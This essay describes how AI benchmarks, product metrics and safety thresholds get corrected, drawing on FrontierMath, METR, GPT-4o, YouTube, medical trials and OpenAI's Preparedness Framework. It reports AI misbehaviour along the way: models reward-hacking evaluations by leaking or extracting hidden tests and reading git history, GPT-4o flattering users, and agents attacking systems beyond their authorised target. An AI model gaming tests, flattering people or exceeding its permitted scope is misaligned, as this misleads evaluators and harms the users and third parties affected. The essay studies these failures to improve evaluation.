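Mathematics should be easy to grade, because a program can compare a model's answer with the correct one. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, consists of unpublished problems that typically take a specialist hours or days. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem before release, but Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

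In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI promised a thorough human review and released a corrected version in June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which together make up 42% of the original 350.

The 5% and 42% figures cover slightly different sets of problems, because the benchmark has since gained 50 especially hard ones. The added problems had a slightly lower error rate (38%) than the others (43%), so they don't explain the difference. More likely, many of the early reviewers missed errors because they read each problem with its solution and found the solution convincing. To catch a subtle mistake, a second mathematician might have to solve the problem without seeing the author's answer. At two days per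 problem, checking the whole benchmark this way would take 700 working days.

People could in principle have found these errors before release, but few organisations would have put in the work required. Models that can work through such problems greatly reduce that work. OpenAI says they did so for SWE-bench Pro, where agents could run the tests and inspect the code for every flagged task.

### Faults that took a stronger model to expose

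Strong models also make existing faults matter more. If the tests for 16% of problems reject every correct answer, a model that can solve 30% of all problems loses about 5 percentage points, and a model that can solve 90% loses about 15. When models fail most problems, a few unfair failures are easy to overlook. If a leading model fails a task in all of many attempts, Anthropic now treats the task as probably broken. With a weak model, the same result would usually just mean that the task was hard.

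Other faults stay hidden until a model does something the designers hadn't considered. In a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The task could test weaker models even if none of them found the loophole. The designers could have searched the policy for loopholes before release, but they would still have had to decide how to grade responses that used them.

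Anthropic also noticed Claude gaining an advantage in some internal evals by reading the git history (a log of changes to the code) left by earlier attempts at the same task. The designers could have prevented this by starting every attempt from a clean copy, even without foreseeing the problem.

Another problem with SWE-bench Verified is that its tasks come from public code, so models can learn the answers in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the correct fix, including the exact line numbers. All the models tested had seen at least some of the problems or solutions.

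What a model remembers from training can hide a faulty test. One task, based on the Django web framework, requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it after recalling that a later version of Django had added a parameter of that name. In all, it solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score rose in the six months before the audit. A careful review in 2024 could have removed the undisclosed requirement, but it couldn't have shown what models trained in 2025 would remember.

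### One model with three time horizons

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a logistic curve to a model's results on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

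$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the expert's time, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ describes how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the model succeeds half the time.

METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same kind of scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

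METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. It also calculated the results with these attempts excluded and with them counted as successes, and the three results differed greatly.

For example, suppose a model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks and makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, of which three are honest successes, three are honest failures and four are cheating. Its success rate on the 16-hour tasks is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating attempts are excluded and 70% if cheating counts as success. The table gives the time horizon under each rule, calculated from a curve through the two success rates, along with METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

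| Treatment of cheating | Hypothetical model | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 9.5 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 16 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | 141 hours | Over 270 hours | None given |

When cheating counts as success, the success rate on the hypothetical curve falls only from 80% to 70% as task length increases from four to 16 hours, so it doesn't reach 50% until far beyond the length of the longest task. METR warns that its tasks give unreliable results for horizons above 16 hours.

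Before GPT-5.6 Sol existed, METR had chosen a rule for scoring attempts in which a model cheats, and the choice had mattered little. All three rules give the same time horizon if a model never cheats, and nearly the same one if it cheats occasionally on short tasks. In June 2025, METR had already reported increasingly clear examples of reward hacking on its tasks. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that excluding those attempts left no data for several of the informative long tasks.

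None of these rules for scoring cheating is right for every purpose. A customer who wants working software has good reason to count a cheating attempt as a failure. But for someone assessing danger, that rule could understate what the model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success gives credit for finding a hole in the test, which is a real skill but not the one being tested. Leaving those attempts out inflates the score if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't otherwise solve.

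A model's measured horizon also depends on whether METR detects its cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating, and several people then review the flagged attempts. If the reviewers missed one of the hypothetical model's four cheating attempts, its horizon under the strictest rule would rise from 9.5 to 11.7 hours.

METR considers none of its three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a figure of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't significantly ahead of other leading models, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential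 information and didn't change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information.

METR could have closed the loopholes in those two tasks if it had known about them, and it had looked for such problems. Five months earlier, METR (2026) had removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to reward-hack. GPT-5.6 Sol still found ways to cheat. METR thinks prompts and exact task wording can also affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might have produced less conflicting figures with different instructions.

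### Scores before and after a correction

METR's January revision also shows that correcting a benchmark has drawbacks. METR added 73 tasks at the same time, and the suite grew overall from 170 tasks to 228. It also moved to new testing software, which it says made a relatively small difference. The table gives the time horizons of three models in minutes.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
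|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as GPT-4's on the old suite and 59 times as long on the new one, although neither model had changed. The margins of error are wide, and most of the new estimates fall within the old margins. Still, the estimated doubling time for horizons, based on models since 2023, fell from 165 days to 131. Combining an old figure for GPT-4 with a new one for GPT-5 would give yet another ratio.

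As with a product team's own suite, the remedy is to rerun the old models on the new suite, but METR did this for only 14 of 33 models. Of the rest, some were no longer publicly available, some needed extensive changes to the scaffold, and some had never been close to the best. To draw a trend starting in 2019, METR had to use old-suite figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

Some corrections don't require new runs. In March, METR fixed a mistake in how it fitted the curve, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed those of older models less (METR, 2026). METR says its results are becoming more sensitive to such analysis choices as models succeed on more of its tasks.

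Removing faulty problems also takes little work if the developer has saved the result for each problem. Suppose a model passed 400 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, including 10 of the 82 faulty ones. Without those 82, it would have passed 390 of 418, and its score would rise from 80% to 93%.

Correcting a benchmark may change models' scores more than their rankings, as building new ImageNet test sets did. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models scored higher across the board on the corrected FrontierMath but ranked in a similar order. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest set.

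OpenAI chose to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because repairing the tests wouldn't have removed the answers that models had already learned. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor et al., 2026) notes that people often retire a benchmark simply because scores are approaching the maximum, and replace it with a harder one. The replacement starts a new series of scores and has its own mistakes. Those in SWE-bench Pro emerged within months of OpenAI recommending it.

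Epoch AI has tried to remove one source of error from a newer mathematics benchmark. Models must write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so the benchmark doesn't need an answer key. But people or models still have to translate each problem into Lean. Of the 68 problems, 50 came from an existing Google project and AI translated the other 18. Epoch AI warns that these translations may contain errors, so a model could prove the wrong statement and still pass.

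## Deployed systems whose metrics or rewards were revised

A benchmark's owner can correct a faulty grader and recalculate the scores, but a company that finds a fault in a reward after release can't undo what its product has already told people. OpenAI faced this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

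### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company prepared model updates. Its developers tested many small changes to training separately, combined them into one model, and evaluated that model for launch. During reinforcement learning, they used reward signals for whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked it, and whether it followed the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave).

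The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed ChatGPT's memory (what it retains about a user), and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

A hypothetical calculation shows how changes that are harmless alone can add up. Suppose a user asks whether to quit a job to sell homemade candles. The main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a signal based on user approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has a share $w$ of the total weight, the flattering answer earns more when

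$$0.6(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w, \quad \text{that is, when } w > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

After a change that gives approval 20% of the weight, the candid answer still scores higher than the flattering one, 0.74 to 0.66. A second change of the same size raises approval's weight to 40%, and the flattering answer then scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. A team that tested each change without the other would accept both, because the candid answer would score higher in each test.

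OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model, which used fixed datasets on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. The small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, said that it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no launch test tracked it and nobody explicitly flagged it. OpenAI chose the favourable test results over the expert testers' doubts and launched the update.

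The A/B tests were a weak check because they measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the developers had just trained the model to earn. The model would probably have done well on that measure whether or not its answers served users better.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In the meantime, the model had been validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time and blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback.

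### A stated aim that nobody measured

The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and Fortune (2025) also reported that the behaviour went against OpenAI's goals for its models. So the revision was a repair to serve goals the company already had, and OpenAI's explanation doesn't involve criteria drift or a change of mind.

Lambert (2025) reports in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that a surprising number of respected people in AI rejected that explanation, believing that the change was intentional and that OpenAI reversed it only because of the backlash. Lambert, who writes about how developers train language models, disagrees and thinks OpenAI made its training more complicated faster than it expanded its tests. He estimates that the company had hundreds of signals to check before release, and suggests that a team with so many can easily believe they cover everything important.

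OpenAI could have learned that flattery was a risk before releasing the update, because researchers had studied sycophancy in language models for years. Lambert also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Users who press the thumbs buttons are judging answers to their own prompts, so a designer could have predicted from the reward alone that the model would err toward flattery. OpenAI's later test for sycophancy uses a fixed set of messages, so a team can run it in private.

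OpenAI also learned from real use how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It calls this one of its biggest lessons and says it hadn't seen as much of this use a year earlier. A flattering reply does more harm to somebody deciding whether to stop taking medication than to somebody choosing a font. But people were already asking earlier versions for such advice, so OpenAI could have learned this from existing conversations without releasing the faulty update.

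A test for sycophancy might not have stopped the launch. Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, agrees in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company should have had such tests, but asks what they would have shown. OpenAI would also have had to decide how high a sycophancy score should block a release, and in April 2025 it would have had to weigh that score against good results on almost everything else.

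### What OpenAI changed and later measured

After the rollback, OpenAI announced several changes to how it evaluates models:

- It would add sycophancy tests to its launch process.
- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
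- For some releases, it would let volunteers try the model in an "alpha" phase before launch.
- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and better measure whether models follow the Model Spec.

It also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the safety report released with GPT-5, compared sycophancy in GPT-5 and GPT-4o. On a fixed set of messages designed to resemble real conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

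OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. The company doesn't say whether the same grader produced the reward and the test scores. If the same grader produced both, some of the improvement may come from the model learning what the grader overlooks, as happened when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model against a weak rubric grader.

A similar gap remained for emotional reliance, where people come to depend on a chatbot for support. OpenAI's researchers were studying this in April 2025, but their work wasn't part of the launch process. In August the company still described emotional reliance as hard to measure, partly because it seemed rare. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an update on 3 October, about two months after GPT-5's release, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI created a set of tests for emotional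 reliance to accompany the update.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes using real conversations to estimate, before release, how often the model would break OpenAI's rules. The company took recent conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply, and labelled the new replies automatically. OpenAI warns that these estimates sometimes have significant biases, because traffic changes and the original context is hard to recreate. The users were also responding to the old model, so a replay can't show how a conversation would have gone if the new model had agreed with them for ten turns. OpenAI's tests for mental health and emotional reliance address this by having simulated users respond to the new model's answers.

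OpenAI also revised a metric for models it had already released. On HealthBench, a longer answer has more chances to satisfy the rubric, so OpenAI now subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. Before the correction, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 and GPT-5 scored 63.1. The correction reversed their order, lowering GPT-5.1 to 50.9 and GPT-5 to 57.7, because GPT-5.1's answers were almost 50% longer. OpenAI calculated the correction by running models at different levels of verbosity, which did not require users.

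In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports on a test built in response, which checks whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, to clarify which alignment tests were built after training and to warn that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability.

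### Clicks and watch time on YouTube

YouTube had revised a metric for similar reasons more than a decade earlier. Its recommendations had favoured videos that people were likely to click, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In March 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that people went on to watch, and that August it explained the change to video makers in *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*. Google's paper *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) likewise says that ranking by clicks often promotes deceptive videos that viewers don't finish.

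Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, recalled in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20% when the company replaced views with watch time as its metric. Judged by views, the change looked like a mistake. YouTube later supplemented watch time with surveys in which viewers rate videos from one to five stars, because people don't value all the time they spend watching.

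Anyone could have predicted that some people would regret a click, but it would have been much harder to predict how far video makers would go to attract clicks once YouTube rewarded them. A private test with existing videos can't reproduce the way video makers adapt to a metric. The YouTube case is a better argument than the GPT-4o case for learning from deployment, though YouTube could have compared clicks with viewing times from the start.

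### When the reviewers change

Most companies have a less dramatic problem than the failures OpenAI and YouTube describe, which is working out whether a product is slowly getting better or worse. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), a preliminary working paper, studied this problem with an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment company micro1. From March to August 2026, three human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews in 14 batches, using a nine-part rubric that included conversation structure, interruptions and delays before the agent replied.

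One reviewer, A, scored interviews in every batch and was the only reviewer until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored about half of each batch, and reviewer C scored part of one. On the same batches, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. (A standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary between interviews.) Zhang and Esposito therefore treat the average score of a batch as

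$$\bar{y}_t = \theta_t + \sum_r s_{rt}\,\gamma_r + \text{noise}$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the agent's true performance in batch $t$, $s_{rt}$ is the share of the batch that reviewer $r$ scored, and $\gamma_r$ is how generous or strict that reviewer is.

Suppose reviewer A gives an agent 80 out of 100 and reviewer B would give it 70. The agent then improves by 5 points. If A did all the scoring before the improvement and the two reviewers split it evenly afterwards, the average is 80 both times and doesn't show the improvement.

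This is roughly what happened at micro1. Between 9 May and 10 August, the raw average rose by only 0.13 standard deviations, but it rose by 0.48 after adjustment for the reviewers. Over the whole period, the adjusted score rose by 0.53, while the raw trend was flat. Reviewer A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, also improved steadily.

The correction was possible because A and B had scored interviews from the same batches. If B had replaced A outright, nobody could have told whether lower scores came from a stricter reviewer or a worse agent. A single correction for strictness wouldn't have worked, because B was 1.40 standard deviations harsher than A about delays and about equally strict on whether the video froze, but flagged fewer critical failures. Zhang and Esposito expect the same problem when a company replaces its grader model with a newer version.

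Their adjustment assumes that each reviewer's standards stay roughly constant. If A and B had both become more lenient over the summer through criteria drift, the agent would appear to have improved. Support tickets offer a partial check because the reviewers didn't write them. Complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about technical problems. The number of interview complaints stayed roughly flat while the number of interviews about doubled. But the company was also recruiting candidates through different channels by then, and some groups may complain more readily than others.

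The overall score also masked a rise in critical failures, such as lost connections or badly unsynchronised video. Around a release on 12 April, the score rose by 0.20 standard deviations, but the share of interviews with a critical failure rose by 4.7 percentage points. A fault in the recording system may explain some of these failures.

### Changes that no release explains

The largest jump in the adjusted score, 0.34 standard deviations, came between 21 May and 1 June, about seven weeks after the most recent recorded release. Zhang and Esposito couldn't determine the cause. Someone may have changed a setting outside the code repository, or the company that supplied the underlying model may have altered it without renaming it. The mix of candidates may also have changed, since software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May.

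To estimate how long an evaluation stays useful, Zhang and Esposito measured how much performance moved between recorded releases. If $P$ is the variance left after the last batch and $q$ is the variance added each week, the uncertainty after $h$ weeks is

$$\sqrt{P + qh}$$

This comes to 0.18 standard deviations after four weeks and 0.25 after eight. After about five weeks it reaches 0.20, as large as the biggest change the company saw around a release, so the company could no longer tell whether a change of that size had happened.

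The five-week figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1 to 21 weeks. It also depends on the jump in late May. The score's other movements between releases are consistent with no change. The agent seems to have changed in occasional steps, so a company can't assume that an evaluation stays valid for about five weeks and then goes out of date. It could evaluate the agent after every release, and at regular intervals in between to catch changes it doesn't know about.

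The reviewers also scored versions that micro1 was testing before release. On one test channel, their average overall impression fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9, but the rubric scores barely changed. The reviewers had noticed something that none of the rubric's nine parts covered, like the testers who thought the new GPT-4o felt off. This time the faulty version never reached job candidates. It is unclear whether the reviewers' scores were the reason, because the change log contains no references to evaluations.

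### Repeating a measurement cheaply

Meta tests an agent that answers employees' and other users' questions about data by asking it the same 519 questions each time and scoring the answers with the same automatic grader. This can avoid disagreements between reviewers, but each run takes about three hours. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) tested how many questions the company could leave out. The paper used the first 287 of 574 past runs, which covered 52 days, to set up several shortcuts, and the other 287 to check them.

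The shortcut that Meta adopted spreads its questions over the full range of difficulty. It estimates difficulty with the Rasch model, in which the chance that run $r$ passes question $i$ is

$$p_{ri} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_r - \beta_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_r$ is the agent's ability in that run and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. To choose 200 questions, She and Lin sorted all 519 by difficulty, divided them into 200 groups of two or three, and took one from each. They also tried adaptive testing, choosing each question based on the answers so far, and reusing old results for questions whose outcome rarely changed.

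| Method, running about 200 of 519 questions | Average error in the pass rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reusing old results | 4.62 |
| Random questions | 1.79 |
| Fixed questions spread by difficulty | 1.40 |
| Adaptive test, one kind of ability | 1.37 |
| Adaptive test, several kinds of ability | 1.03 |

Reusing old results did worst because it assumes the agent hasn't changed on those questions, when the team is trying to find out whether it has. The best adaptive test was the most accurate, but Meta chose the fixed questions because they were simpler to run and let developers compare versions question by question. The same selection also worked fairly well on five other agents, with an average error of 1.47 points at 200 questions.

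One day of data worked about as well as four weeks of data for choosing the questions. She and Lin suggest this may be because the agent was already mature and changed little from day to day. They recommend choosing the questions again after any material change to the model, prompts or tools, and periodically running the full set to check the chosen questions against it.

They didn't test whether the shortcut would detect an update that made the agent worse. Suppose an update lowers the true pass rate from 80% to 79%. With an average error of 1.4 points in each estimate, the short test could easily show an improvement, unless its errors for the two versions were in the same direction.

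The full set of 519 questions is also only a proxy for what users want. Meta's analysts wrote the questions, so a shortcut can match the full benchmark perfectly and still miss a change in what users ask about. The interview study's fresh recordings reflect current use, but a change in the score may come from different candidates. A team could use fixed questions to compare versions and regularly sample real cases to check whether the questions are still the right ones.

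### When the business rule changes

Some revisions follow from a new policy. *AGENT GYM* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google Cloud, suggests handling these without changing the agent. Suppose a company starts accepting invoices under $200 without a purchase order, but its agent still rejects them. An expert describes the correction in plain words, and a language model turns it into a rule with exact conditions. A program then checks that the rule applies to the case in question and looks for other cases it would affect by accident. If the expert approves, the system corrects the agent's later outputs and keeps the originals for comparison.

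The proposal also includes a written rulebook, and a second agent checks each decision against it. A company that changes its policy would have to update the rulebook too, or the checker would keep enforcing the old policy. But the check comes before the correction, and a serious violation stops the process, so after the update the checker might block the invoices that the new rule was meant to fix. Omran and colleagues have built a version for processing invoices but report no results from live use, so it is not known how often this would happen.

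### What companies' records leave out

Records from live products are good evidence that a failure occurred and that existing tests missed it, but poor evidence of how often careful testing would have been enough. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update at length after users had noticed the problem, but a company that catches a similar fault before launch has little reason to publish anything. Companies also decide what outsiders can check. Meta, for instance, hasn't released its questions or the results for each one.

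The interview study has a related gap because there was no similar, unevaluated agent to compare with the one micro1 evaluated. The agent improved during the evaluation, but code changes were no more common in the week after reviewers finished a batch than chance would predict. Zhang and Esposito therefore don't claim that evaluation caused the improvement.

OpenAI could partly answer Adler's question by running its sycophancy test on the version of GPT-4o it withdrew. The GPT-5 comparison used the latest GPT-4o instead. OpenAI would also need to test the earlier updates that drew no such complaints, because a test that would have blocked every update couldn't help it decide which to release. If the withdrawn version scored clearly worse than the others, a test of this kind could have caught the problem before launch.

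## Criteria and change rules set before release

Where a failure can kill, regulators want the standard of success in writing before the product goes on sale. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but withdrawing a drug doesn't undo its effects on patients who have already taken it. Regulators also know that a company that chooses its measure after seeing the results may choose one that makes its product look good.

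### Outcomes registered before a clinical trial

Researchers designing a clinical trial name a primary outcome, the measurement they will use to judge the treatment, such as deaths within a year. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register each trial, including its primary outcome, in a public database before the first patient joins.

Naming one outcome in advance guards against false positives like the one in the jelly bean cartoon. With ten independent outcomes to choose from, a useless drug has a 40% chance of appearing to work on at least one, compared with 5% for a single outcome chosen in advance.

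Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents, shows what can happen when researchers add criteria later. Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008), in *Clinical Trials and Drug Promotion*, compared the published article with the original protocol. The article called paroxetine effective, but the drug had not beaten the placebo on any of the protocol's eight outcomes. The researchers had then tested at least 19 others, and paroxetine did better than the placebo on four of the 27 in total.

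*Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) compared the protocols of 102 Danish trials with their publications. In 62% of the trials, the researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome. They were also more likely to report an outcome fully if it was statistically significant.

Registration didn't end outcome switching. In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues checked 67 trials from five leading journals. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and each added about five outcomes without saying they were new. The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Registration lets outsiders detect a switch, but somebody still has to check, and editors have to act on the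 findings.

Researchers may have a good reason to change a registered outcome, such as the arrival of a better test. The change is much less suspicious if they make it before seeing any results, and readers can judge it if they disclose it in the article. Goldacre and colleagues accepted changes that researchers declared in the article.

Registering an outcome measure before a trial doesn't make it the right measure. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, until a trial that counted deaths found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. The drugs would have counted as a success in a preregistered trial that measured only heartbeats.

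### Medical devices that change after approval

A medical device manufacturer may want to retrain its AI software every few months. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains that the manufacturer would normally need separate authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each significant change. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get certain changes authorised in advance, as part of the original application.

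The current rules are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which dates from August 2025. A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists for an earlier version of the guidance:

- a description of the planned modifications
- the method for developing, testing and introducing them
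- an assessment of their effects, including risks

The method has to cover which data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass, and how users will learn of the update.

Suppose a company sells software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs from one type of camera. It expects clinics to buy a second type, so its plan allows for retraining on the new camera's pictures. The plan requires a test on 400 photographs of diseased eyes. If the software flags a share $\hat{p}$ of them, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be at least 85%:

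$$\hat{p} - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{400}} \ge 0.85$$

If the retrained software flags 360 of the photographs, or 90%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 87.1% and the company can release the update. If it flags 348, or 87%, the lower end is 83.7% and the update fails. The company might then argue that 83% is good enough for a screening tool, but it would need the FDA's agreement to change the pass mark. A real plan would also limit false alarms.

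If the company wants the software to detect glaucoma too, it needs a new submission, because that changes the purpose for which the FDA authorised the device. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that the guidance includes a flowchart and example scenarios to help manufacturers decide whether a change falls outside the plan.

A plan is also flawed if its tests are flawed. If the health-cost algorithm had been a device with such a plan, its maker could have retrained it every year, and it could have passed every test against the cost label while still underestimating the needs of Black patients.

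### Thresholds for models that don't exist yet

Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general models) try to write safety criteria even earlier. In the basic method described by the UK government, a developer specifies risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular safeguards at each one, and prepares to pause development or deployment if those safeguards aren't ready.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing it. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

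OpenAI reserves these thresholds for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The last condition is a good reason to write criteria early, since a developer can't learn by trial and error from irreversible harm. But requiring a risk to be measurable excludes dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for. In 2025 OpenAI placed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards in a separate research category, for which it was still developing tests. It also removed persuasion from the framework.

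A model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit, without human help, previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it couldn't rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was the first to reach it.

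OpenAI could keep the threshold it had written before Astra existed, but it needed new tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model's training data had included test material, so it built a version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's protections and went from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system.

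This may not amount to "many" critical systems. OpenAI chose the cautious interpretation, but a company that wanted to avoid the extra safeguards could use the vagueness of "many" to delay them.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, strengthened its safeguards, and initially limited the model's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI then judged for itself that the safeguards were sufficient. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a minimum acceptable refusal rate.

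Critical is the framework's highest level, so reaching it a second time triggers nothing new. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI gave the same rating in November to a model built specifically to find and exploit security flaws.

### Safety cases before training continues

When a model crosses a threshold, the developer still has to show that its safeguards are good enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

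On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability makes models harder to predict than aircraft or nuclear plants.

Under the guidelines, someone outside the team that wrote the safety case writes a dissent report looking for weaknesses in it, and the training team has to respond, according to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is supposed to have a plan ready to pause every affected run.

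The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there to the public.

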